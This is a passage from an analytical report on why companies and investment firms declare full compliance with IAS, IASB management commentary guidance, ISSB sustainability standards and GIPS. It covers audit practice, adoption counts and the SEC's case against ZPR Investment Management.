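About 20 companies appeared to break standards they said they followed, or to omit disclosures those standards required. The French appliance maker Moulinex claimed full compliance but reported changes in its net debt where IAS required changes in cash. Gucci subtracted short-term loans from its cash. Cairns worked from published reports and presented many of his examples only as possible breaches, so the true number could be higher or lower. Accountancy Age's *Lax auditing undermining IASC goals* reports that at least 20 companies claimed full compliance while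 using policies that conflicted with IAS. If all of them were among the 102 in the table, about one in five claims of full compliance was false.

The same all-or-nothing rule applied in Germany, where claims were increasing. Most of the German, Austrian and Swiss companies that used IAS claimed full compliance. A German company could now replace its national group accounts with IAS accounts, whereas French companies faced new national requirements at the same time as stricter international ones. The difference suggests that such a rule doesn't necessarily make claims rare if compliance saves a company money and foreign investors want it.

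### What the auditors checked

An auditor can approve a company's accounts under national law without considering whether they also comply with IAS. The auditors of more than a third of the 165 companies in Cairns's survey gave no opinion on compliance with IAS. Two companies published no audit report.

Eleven companies claimed full compliance without an audit opinion to support it. They included Moulinex, Essilor, Technip and Norbert Dentressangle, the only four French companies still making the full claim. Cairns thought several of the 11 were clearly breaking the standards. He suspected that their auditors had said nothing about IAS to avoid issuing a qualified opinion, a public statement that something in the accounts is wrong.

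Even when auditors gave an opinion on IAS compliance, some approved accounts that did not fully comply. Erste Bank and the Austrian drug company SanoChemia both received clean opinions despite stating that they had omitted required information. In the magazine column *Audit*, Cairns described how the travel company Kuoni changed its treatment of goodwill in 2000 to comply with IAS. Kuoni thereby in effect admitted that its accounts for the previous three years had not complied, although KPMG had given all three clean opinions.

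These failures also hurt the standards. Cairns wrote that Isaac Hunt, an SEC commissioner, wanted to vote to allow foreign companies to use IAS in the US but first had to be satisfied with how companies were applying them.

In its 2002 draft, the IAASB told auditors how to handle such claims. If accounts departed materially from the standards, the auditor could not give a clean opinion that they complied, or that they were in "substantial compliance". If a company followed national rules and mentioned the international standards only in a note, the auditor had to gather evidence for what the note said and, if it was misleading, qualify the opinion on the accounts prepared under those rules. A company would then risk a qualified audit report by making a claim that no law required.

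### Which companies complied

Street and Bryant (2000), in *Disclosure Level and Compliance with IASs*, compared three groups of companies that claimed to use IAS: those with US listings, those that only filed documents with US regulators, and those that did neither. Companies with US listings or filings complied with more of the required disclosures. Compliance was also higher where the audit opinion said both that the accounts followed IAS and that the auditor had followed international auditing standards.

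*Factors Influencing the Extent of Corporate Compliance with International Accounting Standards* (Street and Gray, 2002) summarises a larger project that Street and Gray published as a monograph in 2001. They studied a worldwide sample of companies that referred to IAS and again found significant non-compliance, especially with disclosure requirements. Companies complied with more of these requirements if they had a US listing or filing, had a listing outside their own region, referred only to IAS, used one of seven large audit firms, or were based in China or Switzerland. Companies based in France, Germany and other Western European countries complied with fewer.

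For the rules on how to measure and present figures, companies that referred only to IAS and used a large audit firm again complied more closely, but Street and Gray did not link a US listing with compliance.

None of this proves that a US listing makes companies comply. Companies that list in New York may already be more willing to publish information, and reconciling their accounts to US GAAP gives them many of the figures IAS requires. SEC staff also checked filings against US rules, so they could miss a breach of IAS. Cairns accused Nokia, which was listed in New York, of omitting pension information that IAS required. According to the magazine CFO, the SEC had probably not noticed because US GAAP apparently did not require the same disclosures. Nokia's managers said they did not know what they were supposed to disclose.

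The link with audit opinions is also hard to interpret. An auditor who tests accounts against IAS may find mistakes and get the company to correct them. But if Cairns was right that some auditors avoided mentioning IAS when they knew of breaches, accounts with an opinion on IAS would show better compliance even if no auditor had prompted a correction. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after their auditors began giving an opinion on IAS.

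Making IAS compulsory did not guarantee compliance either. The New Market, a segment of the Frankfurt stock exchange, required every company, in its listing agreement, to use IAS or US GAAP, according to *IAS versus US GAAP* (1999). Glaum and Street (2003), in *Compliance with Disclosure Requirements at Germany's New Market*, still found considerable non-compliance among these companies. Companies with large audit firms or US listings again complied more. Glaum and Street said their findings added to concern about weak supervision of the German capital market.

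### Serious adopters and label adopters

Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, studied whether investors rewarded companies for adopting IAS or its successor, International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). When companies adopted the standards voluntarily, there was little change on average in how easily investors could trade their shares or in their cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing them.

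Daske and colleagues then separated "serious" adopters, which switched standards as part of a wider effort to be more open with investors, from "label" adopters, which took the name and changed little else. They classified each company by how its incentives to report well, its actual reporting and its reporting environment changed around the time of the switch. Shares became easier to trade and the cost of capital fell for serious adopters, but not for label adopters.

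Investors apparently had ways of judging a company's openness besides its compliance statement. The serious adopters' gains may have had little to do with IAS, because these companies were also changing their reporting in other ways. Daske and colleagues warn against crediting the standards alone. The study's categories do not measure compliance directly, so a label adopter could in principle have met every requirement.

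### The EU makes the standards compulsory

In February 2001, the European Commission proposed to make listed companies use IAS. According to EU Monitor, the aim was to make European markets more efficient and so reduce companies' cost of capital. Only about 20% of the companies in the FTSE Eurotop 300, an index of large European companies, had referred to IAS in their 1999 accounts, and many of those did not comply fully. The EU passed the law in 2002, requiring publicly traded companies to prepare their group accounts under the international standards for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005.

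Daske and colleagues found the same split between serious adopters and adopters in name only when the standards became compulsory. A company could adopt them because the law required it and still report about as openly as before.

Governments could also make exceptions. When the Commission adopted the existing standards into EU law in 2003, it left out the two on financial instruments, IAS 32 and IAS 39, because the IASB was about to revise them. Elsewhere, companies might report under IFRS "as adopted" or "as modified" by their own country, and readers could mistake this for full compliance. In *Reporting Compliance with IFRSs* (2007), IASB staff proposed that such companies describe every difference from the full standards and how it affected their results.

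## Management commentary and sustainability reporting: many users, few declarations

The EU's 2002 law made international standards compulsory for listed companies' group accounts, but not for the narrative report that accompanies them. In that report, managers explain the year's results, the risks the company faces and their plans. It is called a strategic report in Britain and management's discussion and analysis in America. The IASB calls it management commentary and has offered optional guidance on it since 2010. The ISSB's sustainability standards, issued in 2023, are also optional in many countries. A company can claim full compliance with the IASB's guidance or the ISSB's standards only if it meets every requirement, the same rule the IASC adopted for accounts in 1997.

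### Guidance that no country required

The IASB's *Management Commentary* (2010) is a practice statement, not an accounting standard. Managers who use it should explain how far they have followed it and may claim compliance only if they have followed it "in its entirety".

Managers would have trouble knowing whether they had complied with the guidance. The commentary should be "clear and straightforward", concentrate on the most important information and avoid generic statements. It should also include whatever is essential to understanding the business, its strategy, its main risks and resources, its results and prospects, and the measures managers use to judge performance. Honest readers could disagree about whether a commentary meets nearly all of these requirements. A few others are easier to check. For example, if managers published a target last year, they should report the actual result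 and explain any significant difference. A company that missed its sales target and stopped mentioning it would not have followed the guidance, and anyone with both reports could show that.

The IASB left national authorities to decide which companies must publish a management commentary and whether an auditor must examine it. In July 2018, its staff asked national standard-setters about the rules for listed companies, and 24 replied. According to the IASB's *Summary of research on the objective of management commentary* (2018), almost all of their jurisdictions required listed companies to prepare a management commentary, but none required them to apply the practice statement. Many let companies apply it if it did not contradict local rules. A few standard-setters said that some companies did so.

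This is thin evidence of how many companies use the guidance, because the staff asked whether and how companies applied it, but not how many did so or how many claimed to comply. The replies suggest why a company might gain little by claiming compliance. Companies already had to write the report under national rules, and in some places the principles behind those rules were almost identical to the IASB's. A company there could meet much of the practice statement just by obeying the law, and its regulator had no reason to ask about the rest.

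### The dispute over a compliance statement

The IASB decided in 2017 to update the guidance. In September 2020, the board voted 11 to 3 to keep it optional, according to IAS Plus' *Status of the Practice Statements and procedures for issuing management commentary*. It then accepted, by 9 votes to 3, a staff proposal that a company meeting every requirement should have to say so. The staff also proposed that any other company using the guidance should have to explain which requirements it had missed, but this failed with the support of only five members. The board voted 7 to 5 to allow claims of partial compliance.

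Some members were reluctant to allow claims of partial compliance because they saw international standards as a complete set that companies should not pick from. Others thought it made no sense to speak of "compliance" or "requirements" in an optional document. Members also worried that a company could ignore much of the guidance and still make such a claim.

IAS Plus reports that the board voted to allow partial claims without requiring an explanation, but five months later IASB staff recorded the decision as requiring a company making a partial claim to identify the requirements it had not met. The draft text also required the company to give reasons. This was a considerable change, because readers would have learned almost nothing from a bare statement of partial compliance.

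The staff had also asked an advisory group about stronger statements, such as a declaration of responsibility for the commentary or a conclusion that it met particular objectives. The group mostly opposed them, and the staff recommended only that companies name whoever had authorised the commentary and give the date.

The board published its draft on 27 May 2021 with the approval of all 13 members and received 82 comment letters, according to the IASB's *Due process steps* (2024). The IASB staff's *Feedback summary—Identification, authorisation and statement of compliance* (2022) reports that most respondents who addressed compliance, including all the investors, supported a compulsory statement of full compliance. They argued that it would show investors how managers had prepared the commentary, make managers pay more attention to its quality and give auditors a basis for their work.

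The accounting firm EY objected that compliance statements blurred the difference between standards and guidance. China's finance ministry and its accounting standards committee also questioned whether an optional guideline should have a compliance statement. A few respondents thought the condition for a full statement was too strict, or that requiring one would discourage companies from using the guidance.

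Partial claims also had majority support. KPMG thought such claims would let companies start with part of the guidance and move towards full compliance. But Canada's Accounting Standards Board warned that a partial claim could cover only a very small portion of the commentary or leave out critical parts. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on financial reporting, expected auditors to have difficulty with partial claims.

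CPA Australia and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand argued that a qualified statement of compliance would suggest either that the guidance was unsuitable or that the company had failed to follow it. They predicted that companies would probably omit the statement unless a regulator required it. They offered no count of companies to support this, but their reasoning matches Milgrom's theory that readers assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds.

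Accountancy Europe, which represents Europe's accountancy profession, found the draft too general for companies to know which requirements they had to meet. The board had listed those requirements in a separate explanation of its reasoning, and a few respondents asked it to move the list into the guidance itself.

### The 2025 revision

The IASB issued the revised practice statement on 23 June 2025, and it still allows two kinds of compliance statement. A company that meets every requirement must make an explicit and unqualified statement of compliance. One that meets only some may make a qualified statement if it identifies the departures and gives the reasons for them. The guidance remains optional. New Zealand's standard-setter, for example, lets companies choose whether to apply it, according to XRB's *IFRS Practice Statement 1*.

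Some respondents wanted an exception for commercially sensitive information, but the board refused, as staff explain in the IFRS Foundation's *Project Summary and Feedback Statement* (2025). A company may still withhold information that would seriously prejudice its interests, but it must then make a qualified statement, for which it can give commercial sensitivity as the reason. A manufacturer with one secret supply contract could therefore be unable to claim full compliance, even if the rest of its commentary were exemplary, and would have to let competitors know that it was withholding something.

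The IFRS Foundation expects the revised guidance to cost companies little, because the information comes from what managers already use to run the business. If so, the cost of gathering data would not explain an absence of compliance claims, but legal caution still might. The commentary must be complete, neutral and free from error, but managers naturally describe their own work favourably. *Insights on Management Commentary in financial reports* (Botica Redmayne, Laswad and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study that found New Zealand's 50 largest listed companies generally gave good news too much emphasis and bad news too little. A shareholder who had lost money could complain of the same bias in a commentary that managers had declared fully compliant.

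The board intended the new requirements to be specific enough for regulators to enforce and auditors to test, but it did not set any level of external assurance, according to Deloitte's *IASB publishes revised practice statement on management commentary* (2025). Readers may not want much assurance, though the evidence is a small survey in one country. Botica Redmayne and colleagues surveyed 20 auditors, 11 people who prepare company reports and 16 who use them. Thirteen auditors thought that assurance would make management commentary more useful, but only four preparers and seven users agreed. Thirteen of the 16 users wanted management commentary to be compulsory, but only three of those 13 also wanted compulsory assurance.

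There seems to be no public count of companies that declare compliance with either version of the practice statement. It is too early to expect one for the revised version, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 23 June 2025, according to EY's *The IFRS Practice Statement 1 Management Commentary (Revised)* (2025). Unless it adopts the revision early, a company that reports by calendar year will first use it for 2026 and publish the result in 2027. For the 2010 version, the main evidence that declarations are rare is that few standard-setters could identify any users.

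### How far British companies followed an optional statement

Researchers can measure compliance whether or not companies declare it. *Corporate compliance with non-mandatory statements of best practice* (Mangena and Tauringana, 2007) studied the interim reports, published partway through the financial year, of 259 companies listed in London. It compared them with an optional statement on what interim reports should contain, issued by the Accounting Standards Board, then the UK's standard-setter.

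The companies disclosed 74.5% of the recommended items, a high share for a voluntary document, but they did not comply fully. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a company with that score could not truthfully declare compliance, and making no declaration would hide how much useful information it had reported.

Companies disclosed more of the items if their auditors were involved, and if their audit committees were more independent or had more financial expertise. Larger companies also disclosed more, as did those that were listed on several exchanges, paid an interim dividend or issued new shares. As in the studies of IAS compliance, the link with auditor involvement does not prove that auditors improved the reports, because companies that already took their reports seriously may have been more likely to involve auditors.

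Mangena and Tauringana concluded that full compliance might be unattainable without regulation. Their results suggest that auditors could help a company comply more closely with a standard, but not fully. But the study measured what companies disclosed, so it cannot show whether involving an auditor would have made them more willing to declare compliance.

### What the ISSB requires

The ISSB Standards make full compliance easier in the first year. The IFRS Foundation lists five temporary reliefs, and a company that uses all of them may still state that it complies.

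| Subject | First year | Second year onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Climate only | All sustainability-related risks and opportunities |
| Publication date | After the accounts, with the half-year report | At the same time as the accounts |
| Figures for the previous year | Not required | Required, but in the second year only for topics reported in the first |
| Method for measuring emissions | The company may keep its existing method | The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, unless a regulator requires another method |
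| Scope 3 emissions | Not required | Required |

Norvale, the hypothetical packaging maker, used only the Scope 3 relief. Had it used all five, its second report would have had to add several kinds of information, including matters such as water use or working conditions if they could affect its prospects, and be ready in time for the annual accounts. A company that misses these deadlines can no longer claim compliance. The IFRS Foundation tells it to state that it partially applies the standards and to identify the requirements it has not met. Managers who foresee that embarrassment may delay their first declaration until they can repeat it every year.

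Other allowances are permanent. A company that lacks the skills or resources to calculate how climate change will affect its finances can describe the effects in words. It can also use a simpler, qualitative scenario analysis to consider how it would fare under different climate futures. A company that does either can still claim compliance. A small company could therefore comply with a much less sophisticated report than a large bank would need, although it would have to judge for itself how much was enough.

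Besides the "partially applies" statement, the IFRS Foundation offers another model statement for companies that are not ready to comply. In it, the company states that it has applied the standards "to the extent possible for this year" and that its report describes each omitted disclosure and the reason for omitting it. The company also names the year by which it intends to fill the gaps. This gives readers much more to check than the "partially applies" statement does.

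### The 2025 count

The IFRS Foundation tracks how companies refer to the ISSB Standards and gives the data to members of its Sustainability Alliance. The public figures come second-hand from esg.guide (2025) and cover only part of 2025.

| What the company said about the ISSB Standards | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 30 | 1.4% |
| It is partially aligned | 477 | 23.0% |
| It plans to align | 1,567 | 75.6% |
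| Total | 2,074 | 100% |

Three-quarters of these companies had only announced a plan, so nobody would expect them to declare compliance yet. But even among the 507 companies that said they had applied the standards at least in part, only 30, or about 6%, declared full compliance. By contrast, in Cairns's survey of 1999 accounts, more than 60% of the companies that referred to IAS claimed full compliance.

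No public update of the full count seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest substitute is a review in *Insight* by Girella (2026), a member of the IFRS Foundation's staff. It covered 152 reports by companies that use the Integrated Reporting Framework, an older guide to explaining how a business creates value. All 152 stated either compliance or partial alignment with the ISSB Standards, but Girella did not give separate figures for the two. The sample also left out companies that do not use the framework, so it cannot show whether declarations have become more common.

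### New standards, missing data and national rules

The simplest explanation for the low number is that the standards were new. They took effect for financial years beginning in 2024, so most companies had their first chance to use them in time for the 2025 count. Interest was growing quickly. In late 2024, the IFRS Foundation had reported just over 1,000 companies that referred to the ISSB, according to FM magazine's *IFRS highlights global progress on climate disclosures*. Emmanuel Faber, the ISSB's chair, wrote in the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that many companies would first report in accordance with the standards in 2026.

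If few firms declare compliance mainly because the sustainability standards are new, declarations should rise steeply over the next few years, including in countries where the standards remain optional. There is some reason to doubt this, because the practice statement on management commentary had been available for almost eight years when the IASB surveyed standard-setters, and few knew of any users. But the comparison is imperfect, since far more governments have adopted the sustainability standards.

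Missing data probably matters too. Few public companies had met even the older climate recommendations in full. The IFRS Foundation reports that in December 2025 the board eased some of its rules on greenhouse gas emissions after companies had trouble applying them. Most of the companies in Girella's sample had published integrated reports for seven to ten years. This suggests that experience helps, though Girella did not compare them with companies that had ignored the ISSB.

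The first-year reliefs weaken this explanation somewhat, because they let a company leave out Scope 3 emissions, often the hardest to measure, and every subject except climate. Some of the 477 companies that claimed partial alignment might have been able to claim full compliance for a year by using all the reliefs. Others may have lacked something that no relief covers, such as an account of how climate risks would affect their finances.

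National rules can also discourage declarations. A government that adopts the ISSB Standards may change them, and a company that follows the national version may then fall short of the original. The company has to meet the national rules anyway, so doing the remaining work would only allow it to declare compliance with the original as well. European companies face a separate set of standards. Girella found that companies publishing separate ISSB reports often limited them to climate, either to meet regulatory needs or because they were introducing the standards in stages.

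Faber wants to make declaring compliance more useful to companies. He has invited regulators to discuss a "global passport", under which they would accept reports that follow the standards as the ISSB issued them, with some local conditions if necessary. If regulators agreed, a company with investors in several countries could save money by complying with the original text, and it would have a reason to declare that it had. The IASC hoped for a similar concession from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1990s.

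Compulsory rules might instead account for some of the 30 declarations. Most of the declaring companies were in Asia, which esg.guide found paradoxical because sustainability reporting had been slower to spread there. A national mandate could explain the pattern, but the published figures do not separate companies that had to comply from those that chose to. If some had to, fewer than 30 declarations were voluntary. esg.guide also mentions the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which said that its report for 2024 was in accordance with the ISSB Standards. A national mandate is unlikely to explain that decision, because the bank is an international organisation owned mostly by governments.

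Mandates will make later counts harder to interpret. By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards on a voluntary or compulsory basis, according to OneStop ESG's *ISSB Adoption Reaches 35 Jurisdictions as Brazil Retreats and South Korea Expands* (2026). The IFRS Foundation's figure of 40 in March included jurisdictions that were still adopting them. South Korea was moving to bring more companies under its rules, so a rise in declarations there would show little about voluntary behaviour. Brazil had replaced compulsory reporting with a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company may decline to comply if it gives its reasons. Declarations there could be more informative, because Brazilian companies had been preparing for a mandate and can now choose.

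### Plenty of assurance, but on other things

Assurance on sustainability data is common among large companies, so a lack of outsiders to check the data is unlikely to explain why companies don't declare compliance. The share of large G20 companies with assurance on at least some of their sustainability disclosures rose from 51% in 2019 to 73% in 2023, according to The Accountant's *More Global Companies Seek Assurance on Sustainability Reporting*, and reached 75% in 2024. The share using audit firms for this work rose from 55% in 2023 to 59% in 2024, according to The Trusted Professional.

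If the 2,074 companies in the ISSB count bought assurance at the same 75% rate, about 1,550 of them had an outsider check some of their data, yet only 30 declared compliance. The real number with assurance could be well below 1,550, since the count may include many smaller companies, but it would have to be tiny for a shortage of assurance providers to explain why so few declared compliance.

Most of the growth in assurance came before the ISSB issued its standards in June 2023, so companies were buying it without any ISSB claim to support. Lee White, the chief executive of IFAC, attributed the spread of voluntary reporting and assurance to investor demand, as quoted in Accounting Today's *More companies get assurance on sustainability reporting*. IFAC represents accountants, who sell assurance, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, large companies will pay for an outside check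 when investors want one, and the shortage of compliance claims might mean that investors have not yet asked for them.

These figures are not evidence that auditors have been testing claims of compliance. Companies most often seek assurance for their greenhouse gas emissions data, according to AICPA & CIMA's *More Global Companies Seek Assurance on Sustainability Reporting* (2025). One company in Girella's sample planned to keep its ISSB disclosures out of its sustainability report partly because the two had different assurance processes and scopes. Extending an existing audit to cover the ISSB Standards may therefore require substantial new work.

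Even so, the lack of such an audit can directly deter only companies that already comply from declaring it. By their own account, the 1,567 companies with plans and the 477 with partial alignment did not yet comply fully. Some of the 477 may have understated their compliance, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, and an auditor's conclusion on the whole report might have persuaded them to claim full compliance. For the rest, an audit could help only indirectly, by making a future claim credible enough to justify the cost of complying.

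## Investment performance standards: many declarations without a compulsory audit

At the end of 2023, 1,757 investment firms claimed to comply with the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), according to CFA Institute's *GIPS Compliance by the Numbers* (2024). None needed an outside check to do so. A firm that falls short of GIPS cannot make a partial claim instead, as a company that uses the ISSB Standards can. Investment firms evidently have reasons to declare compliance that most companies in the ISSB count lacked.

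### How accurate figures can mislead

Investment firms win clients largely by showing their past returns. In the 1980s, American firms could largely choose which returns to show, and pension funds noticed that nearly every manager who pitched to them reported above-average returns. The Los Angeles Times (1992) told investors to ask whether a manager had removed lost accounts from its figures, since clients often leave because of poor results.

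Suppose a manager runs five accounts of $10 million each, which return 12%, 10%, 8%, −2% and −8% in one year. The average is 4%, while the market returns 6%. The clients with the two worst accounts then leave. If the manager publishes a record of only the three remaining accounts, every figure used is correct, but the average for the year becomes 10%. The manager appears to have beaten the market by four points, despite having trailed it by two.

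The effect grows with time. If the same thing happened for five years, with new clients replacing those who left, the published record would suggest that $100 had grown to $161, when at the true average return it would have grown to about $122. A manager that showed only its best account each year could advertise growth to $176.

A US professional body published rules against such practices in 1987. Its successor, the Association for Investment Management and Research (AIMR), revised them in *Performance Presentation Standards* (1993). A firm had to put every fee-paying account it controlled into at least one "composite", a group of accounts that follow the same strategy. It also had to keep closed accounts in the composite's record for the periods before they closed. AIMR later became CFA Institute, and in 1999 the first GIPS standards extended these principles to other countries.

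### What a firm must do before it claims compliance

Under the 2020 edition of the standards, the whole firm, not just one successful fund, must have met the requirements for at least five years before it can claim compliance, or since it was founded if that is more recent. It needs written policies and enough records to support every figure it presents. It must try to give every prospective client a report in the required form. CFA Institute also requires the firm to list discontinued composites for five years, so a prospective client can ask about strategies that failed.

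A firm that finds a material error in a report must correct the report and send the new version to current clients who received the old one.

A firm has some say over what counts as "the firm", which softens the all-or-nothing rule a little. It may define itself as a subsidiary or division, provided it presents that unit to the public as a distinct business. CFA Institute recommends the broadest meaningful definition but does not require it. A bank could therefore claim compliance for its pension-fund business and leave out a separate division for wealthy families.

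Firms can also exclude accounts that are too small to follow a strategy properly. According to a white paper by the consultancy ACA Group, cited in *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026), 60% of firms with more than $10 billion in assets set a minimum account size. A firm cannot raise the minimum retroactively to exclude an account that performed badly.

CFA Institute prescribes the wording of the claim. The firm states that it "claims compliance" with GIPS and has prepared the report accordingly. If it has hired a verifier, it gives the dates covered and adds a set paragraph on the limits of verification. Otherwise, it must state that it "has not been independently verified". The firm may add to this text but not cut it, so readers learn whether verification took place without having to ask.

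Firms must also notify CFA Institute every year, and new claimants must do so before they publicly claim compliance, according to CFA Institute (2026). CFA Institute therefore has a list of who claims to comply, which many standard-setters lack. The public version is incomplete because slightly more than 100 organisations have chosen to stay off it. In South Africa, 38 managers said they complied but only 25 appeared on the list, according to EBnet's *How to know if an Investment Manager is compliant*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 13 opted out or whether some failed to notify CFA Institute.

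### Which firms claim compliance

Adding 21 asset owners, such as pension funds that manage their own money, brings the total for the end of 2023 to 1,778 organisations, including 1,355 in the US and 87 in the UK. CFA Institute describes the total as fairly stable, with new claimants roughly replacing those that merge, close or withdraw. Shashoua puts the number at more than 1,600 in March 2026. This does not necessarily mean the number fell, because the 2023 total would be below 1,680 without the organisations that stay off the public list.

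No one seems to have counted all the firms that could claim compliance, so the overall rate is unknown. Surveys are a poor substitute for a count. In CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards Dispelling Compliance Cost Verification Myths* (2017), 75% of the asset managers who responded claimed compliance, but managers with no interest in GIPS had little reason to answer.

Better figures exist for a few groups. Chief Investment Officer's *As OCIO Assets Grow, GIPS Standards Aim to Bring Consistency* reports ACA's estimate for outsourced chief investment officers, firms that make investment decisions for pension funds and other institutions. The figure for asset owners comes from CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Asset Owner Performance Survey Report* (2025), which had 63 respondents.

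| Group | Share claiming compliance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 largest asset managers | 100% | End of 2023 |
| 100 largest asset managers | 85% | End of 2023 |
| Asset owners in the survey | 31% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Outsourced chief investment officers | About 25% | September 2023 |

The figures for the largest managers include firms that claim compliance for only some of their assets. Small firms also claim compliance. Just over a third of the claimants that reported their size in 2016 managed less than $1 billion, according to CFA Institute's *Out of Top 100 Asset Management Firms Globally 85 Claim GIPS Compliance* (2017).

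### Clients who ask about GIPS

In the 2024 survey, 19% of asset owners required outside managers of liquid assets, such as shares and bonds, to comply with GIPS, and another 49% asked about compliance. For illiquid assets, such as private equity and property, only 8% required it and 33% asked.

These percentages probably overstate demand. About 20 of the 63 respondents claimed compliance themselves, but CFA Institute had counted only 21 such asset owners worldwide at the end of 2023. Even if several more began claiming compliance before the survey, the survey seems to have attracted organisations with an unusual interest in GIPS. The gap between liquid and illiquid assets is more informative, because the same people answered both questions.

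Sean Gilligan, a consultant who advises firms on GIPS, told Shashoua that managers of alternative assets avoid complying with the standards if clients don't require it. Clients in turn are reluctant to require it because they would have fewer managers to choose from.

The ban on partial claims and the freedom to skip verification apply equally to liquid and illiquid managers, so neither rule can explain the difference between the two groups. Client demand can explain it, though perhaps not fully, because the standards originally suited managers of conventional accounts better, and CFA Institute added more guidance for alternative managers only in 2020.

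Outsourced chief investment officers said the standards did not fit their business either. CFA Institute wrote separate guidance for them, which took effect in December 2025. Brad Alford, who helps institutions choose such firms, told Chief Investment Officer that eight of the ten largest would be verified by the end of the year and that some of his clients now consider only compliant firms. The guidance and the demand came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to compliance. Alford found it ironic that these firms had once forced money managers to adopt GIPS without adopting it themselves.

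Asset owners, by contrast, generally don't compete for clients. In the 2024 survey, 59% gave their boards returns net of all fees and costs, as GIPS requires, but only 31% claimed compliance. Some of those that didn't claim it told CFA Institute that they saw no benefit in doing so or that it would take too much time and money. Many would also have had more work to do, since reporting net returns is only one of the requirements. Still, much of the conduct GIPS requires is evidently more common than claims of compliance.

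Clients were demanding compliance with performance standards before GIPS existed. PLANSPONSOR reported on a survey about the earlier AIMR standards in which 71% of pension sponsors always asked prospective managers about compliance and 58.1% required it. Only 41.9% asked about verification in their requests for proposals, so many apparently cared more about the claim than about proof of it.

### The case against ZPR Investment Management

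A firm that makes a false claim to attract these clients can face serious penalties. The best-documented example is ZPR Investment Management, a small Florida firm, and its owner, Max Zavanelli. The SEC set out the facts in *In the Matter of ZPR Investment Management, Inc., and Max E. Zavanelli* (2015).

In 2006, ZPR hired a verifier, Ashland Partners, to help it comply with GIPS and to check its compliance every quarter. Zavanelli considered compliance very important for marketing to institutions and wanted "bragging rights". In early 2008, ZPR advertised its compliance in financial magazines and included the returns that the GIPS advertising guidelines required.

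Then ZPR's performance worsened. In the first half of 2008, its small-company strategy lost 17.02%, while its benchmark, the Russell 2000 index, lost 9.38%. An advertisement that October should have included these figures, but ZPR left them out, along with the required returns for shorter periods. The advertisement showed a ten-year gain of 277.60%, against 71.21% for the index, and still stated that ZPR complied with GIPS. Advertisements in November and December had similar omissions.

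ZPR's operations manager had warned Zavanelli that the new format broke the guidelines. Zavanelli replied that prospective clients would get the missing figures before they invested. The firm had sent an earlier advertisement to Ashland for review but did not send this one.

Ashland told ZPR in November 2008 that newsletters claiming compliance also had to follow the guidelines, but ZPR's April 2009 newsletter mentioned Ashland's verification and omitted required returns. SEC staff examined ZPR that year and reported the problem with its advertising in January 2010, and ZPR promised to correct it. Ashland resigned in July 2010 because it was no longer comfortable attesting to ZPR's claim, but ZPR's entry in a Morningstar database that September still described it as verified "to the present". In 2011, ZPR published three more advertisements that claimed compliance without the required figures.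 Zavanelli later conceded that he could have run them without mentioning GIPS.

The SEC began proceedings in April 2013. ZPR argued that its returns were accurate and that outsiders had verified its compliance. The SEC answered that verifying a firm's performance records does not establish that its advertisements follow the guidelines. In October 2015, it fined ZPR $250,000 and Zavanelli $570,000 and barred him from the industry. Some of the penalties also related to false statements that ZPR was not under SEC investigation.

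ZPR and Zavanelli appealed. The main question in the federal appeals court's ruling of June 2017, reproduced in FindLaw's *ZPR Investment Management Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, was whether the false claims were material to a reasonable investor. The court found that the claims in the advertisements were material, because institutional clients "screen" managers for GIPS compliance and because claiming compliance led readers to think they were seeing standardised returns. Sending the missing figures later did not help ZPR, because the advertisement had already attracted the client's interest.

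The court disagreed with the SEC about one newsletter, from December 2009. On one page ZPR wrote that all its numbers complied with GIPS, but on the next, under a bold heading, it wrote that the report did not. The court ruled that this disclaimer was clear enough to make the false statement immaterial. It cut Zavanelli's fine by $75,000, to $495,000, and told the SEC to reconsider the amount of the firm's fine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018 (*ZPR Inv. Mgmt., Inc. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, 2018).

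The SEC relied on general rules against deceiving clients, much as US consumer-protection officials do when they pursue false privacy claims. Some of the SEC's rules cover negligence as well as deliberate fraud, so an honest but careless firm could break them.

The ruling also ties liability to client demand, because the court took clients' interest in GIPS as evidence that lying about compliance mattered. A false claim about a standard that no investor had heard of would be less profitable but also harder to punish. The simple rule for when a firm should claim compliance leaves out this link, because it treats the value of being believed and the expected penalty as separate.

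It is hard to know how much this deters other firms. Seven years passed between the first false advertisement and the SEC's decision, and ZPR was unusually easy to catch because anyone who knew the guidelines could spot the missing returns. A firm that dropped a bad account from a composite would leave no sign of it in an advertisement. The risk of liability has not stopped American firms from declaring compliance, since they account for about three-quarters of all claimants.

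### Whether a claim brings in money or better reporting

Most of the evidence that GIPS compliance attracts clients is testimony from people in the industry, who don't all agree. Witnesses in the ZPR case said institutions would not seriously consider a manager that did not comply. Gilligan said it was hard to persuade some firms to spend the time and money when compliance was not bringing in more investors. Both may be right about different parts of the market. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the money flowing into similar firms before and after some of them claimed compliance.

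*GIPS and Hedge Funds* (Foster, Pyles and Ngo, 2021) matched data on hedge funds around the world with CFA Institute's list of compliant firms. Only a minority of funds had chosen to comply. These funds tended to be smaller, with less experienced managers, and were more likely to use a Big Four accounting firm as their auditor. They charged lower performance fees, but their past returns did not differ significantly from those of other funds.

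Foster and colleagues conclude that compliance serves as extra certification for funds that need it. This fits signalling theory, since an unknown manager has more to gain from credibility than a famous one. However, almost all of the very largest conventional asset managers claim compliance. Perhaps their clients require it before considering a manager, while hedge fund clients rarely ask for it and only the less established funds find it worth the trouble.

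The study does not show that compliant funds report their returns more accurately. Equal performance could mean that both groups report honestly or that both report inaccurately. Lower fees may reflect the weaker bargaining position of small funds.

### Why firms pay for verification

Of the 1,778 organisations that claimed compliance at the end of 2023, 1,468, or 83%, told CFA Institute they had undergone verification. The other 310 relied on self-declaration alone. That is still about ten times the number of companies that declared compliance with the ISSB Standards in 2025, but the two groups differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about audits.

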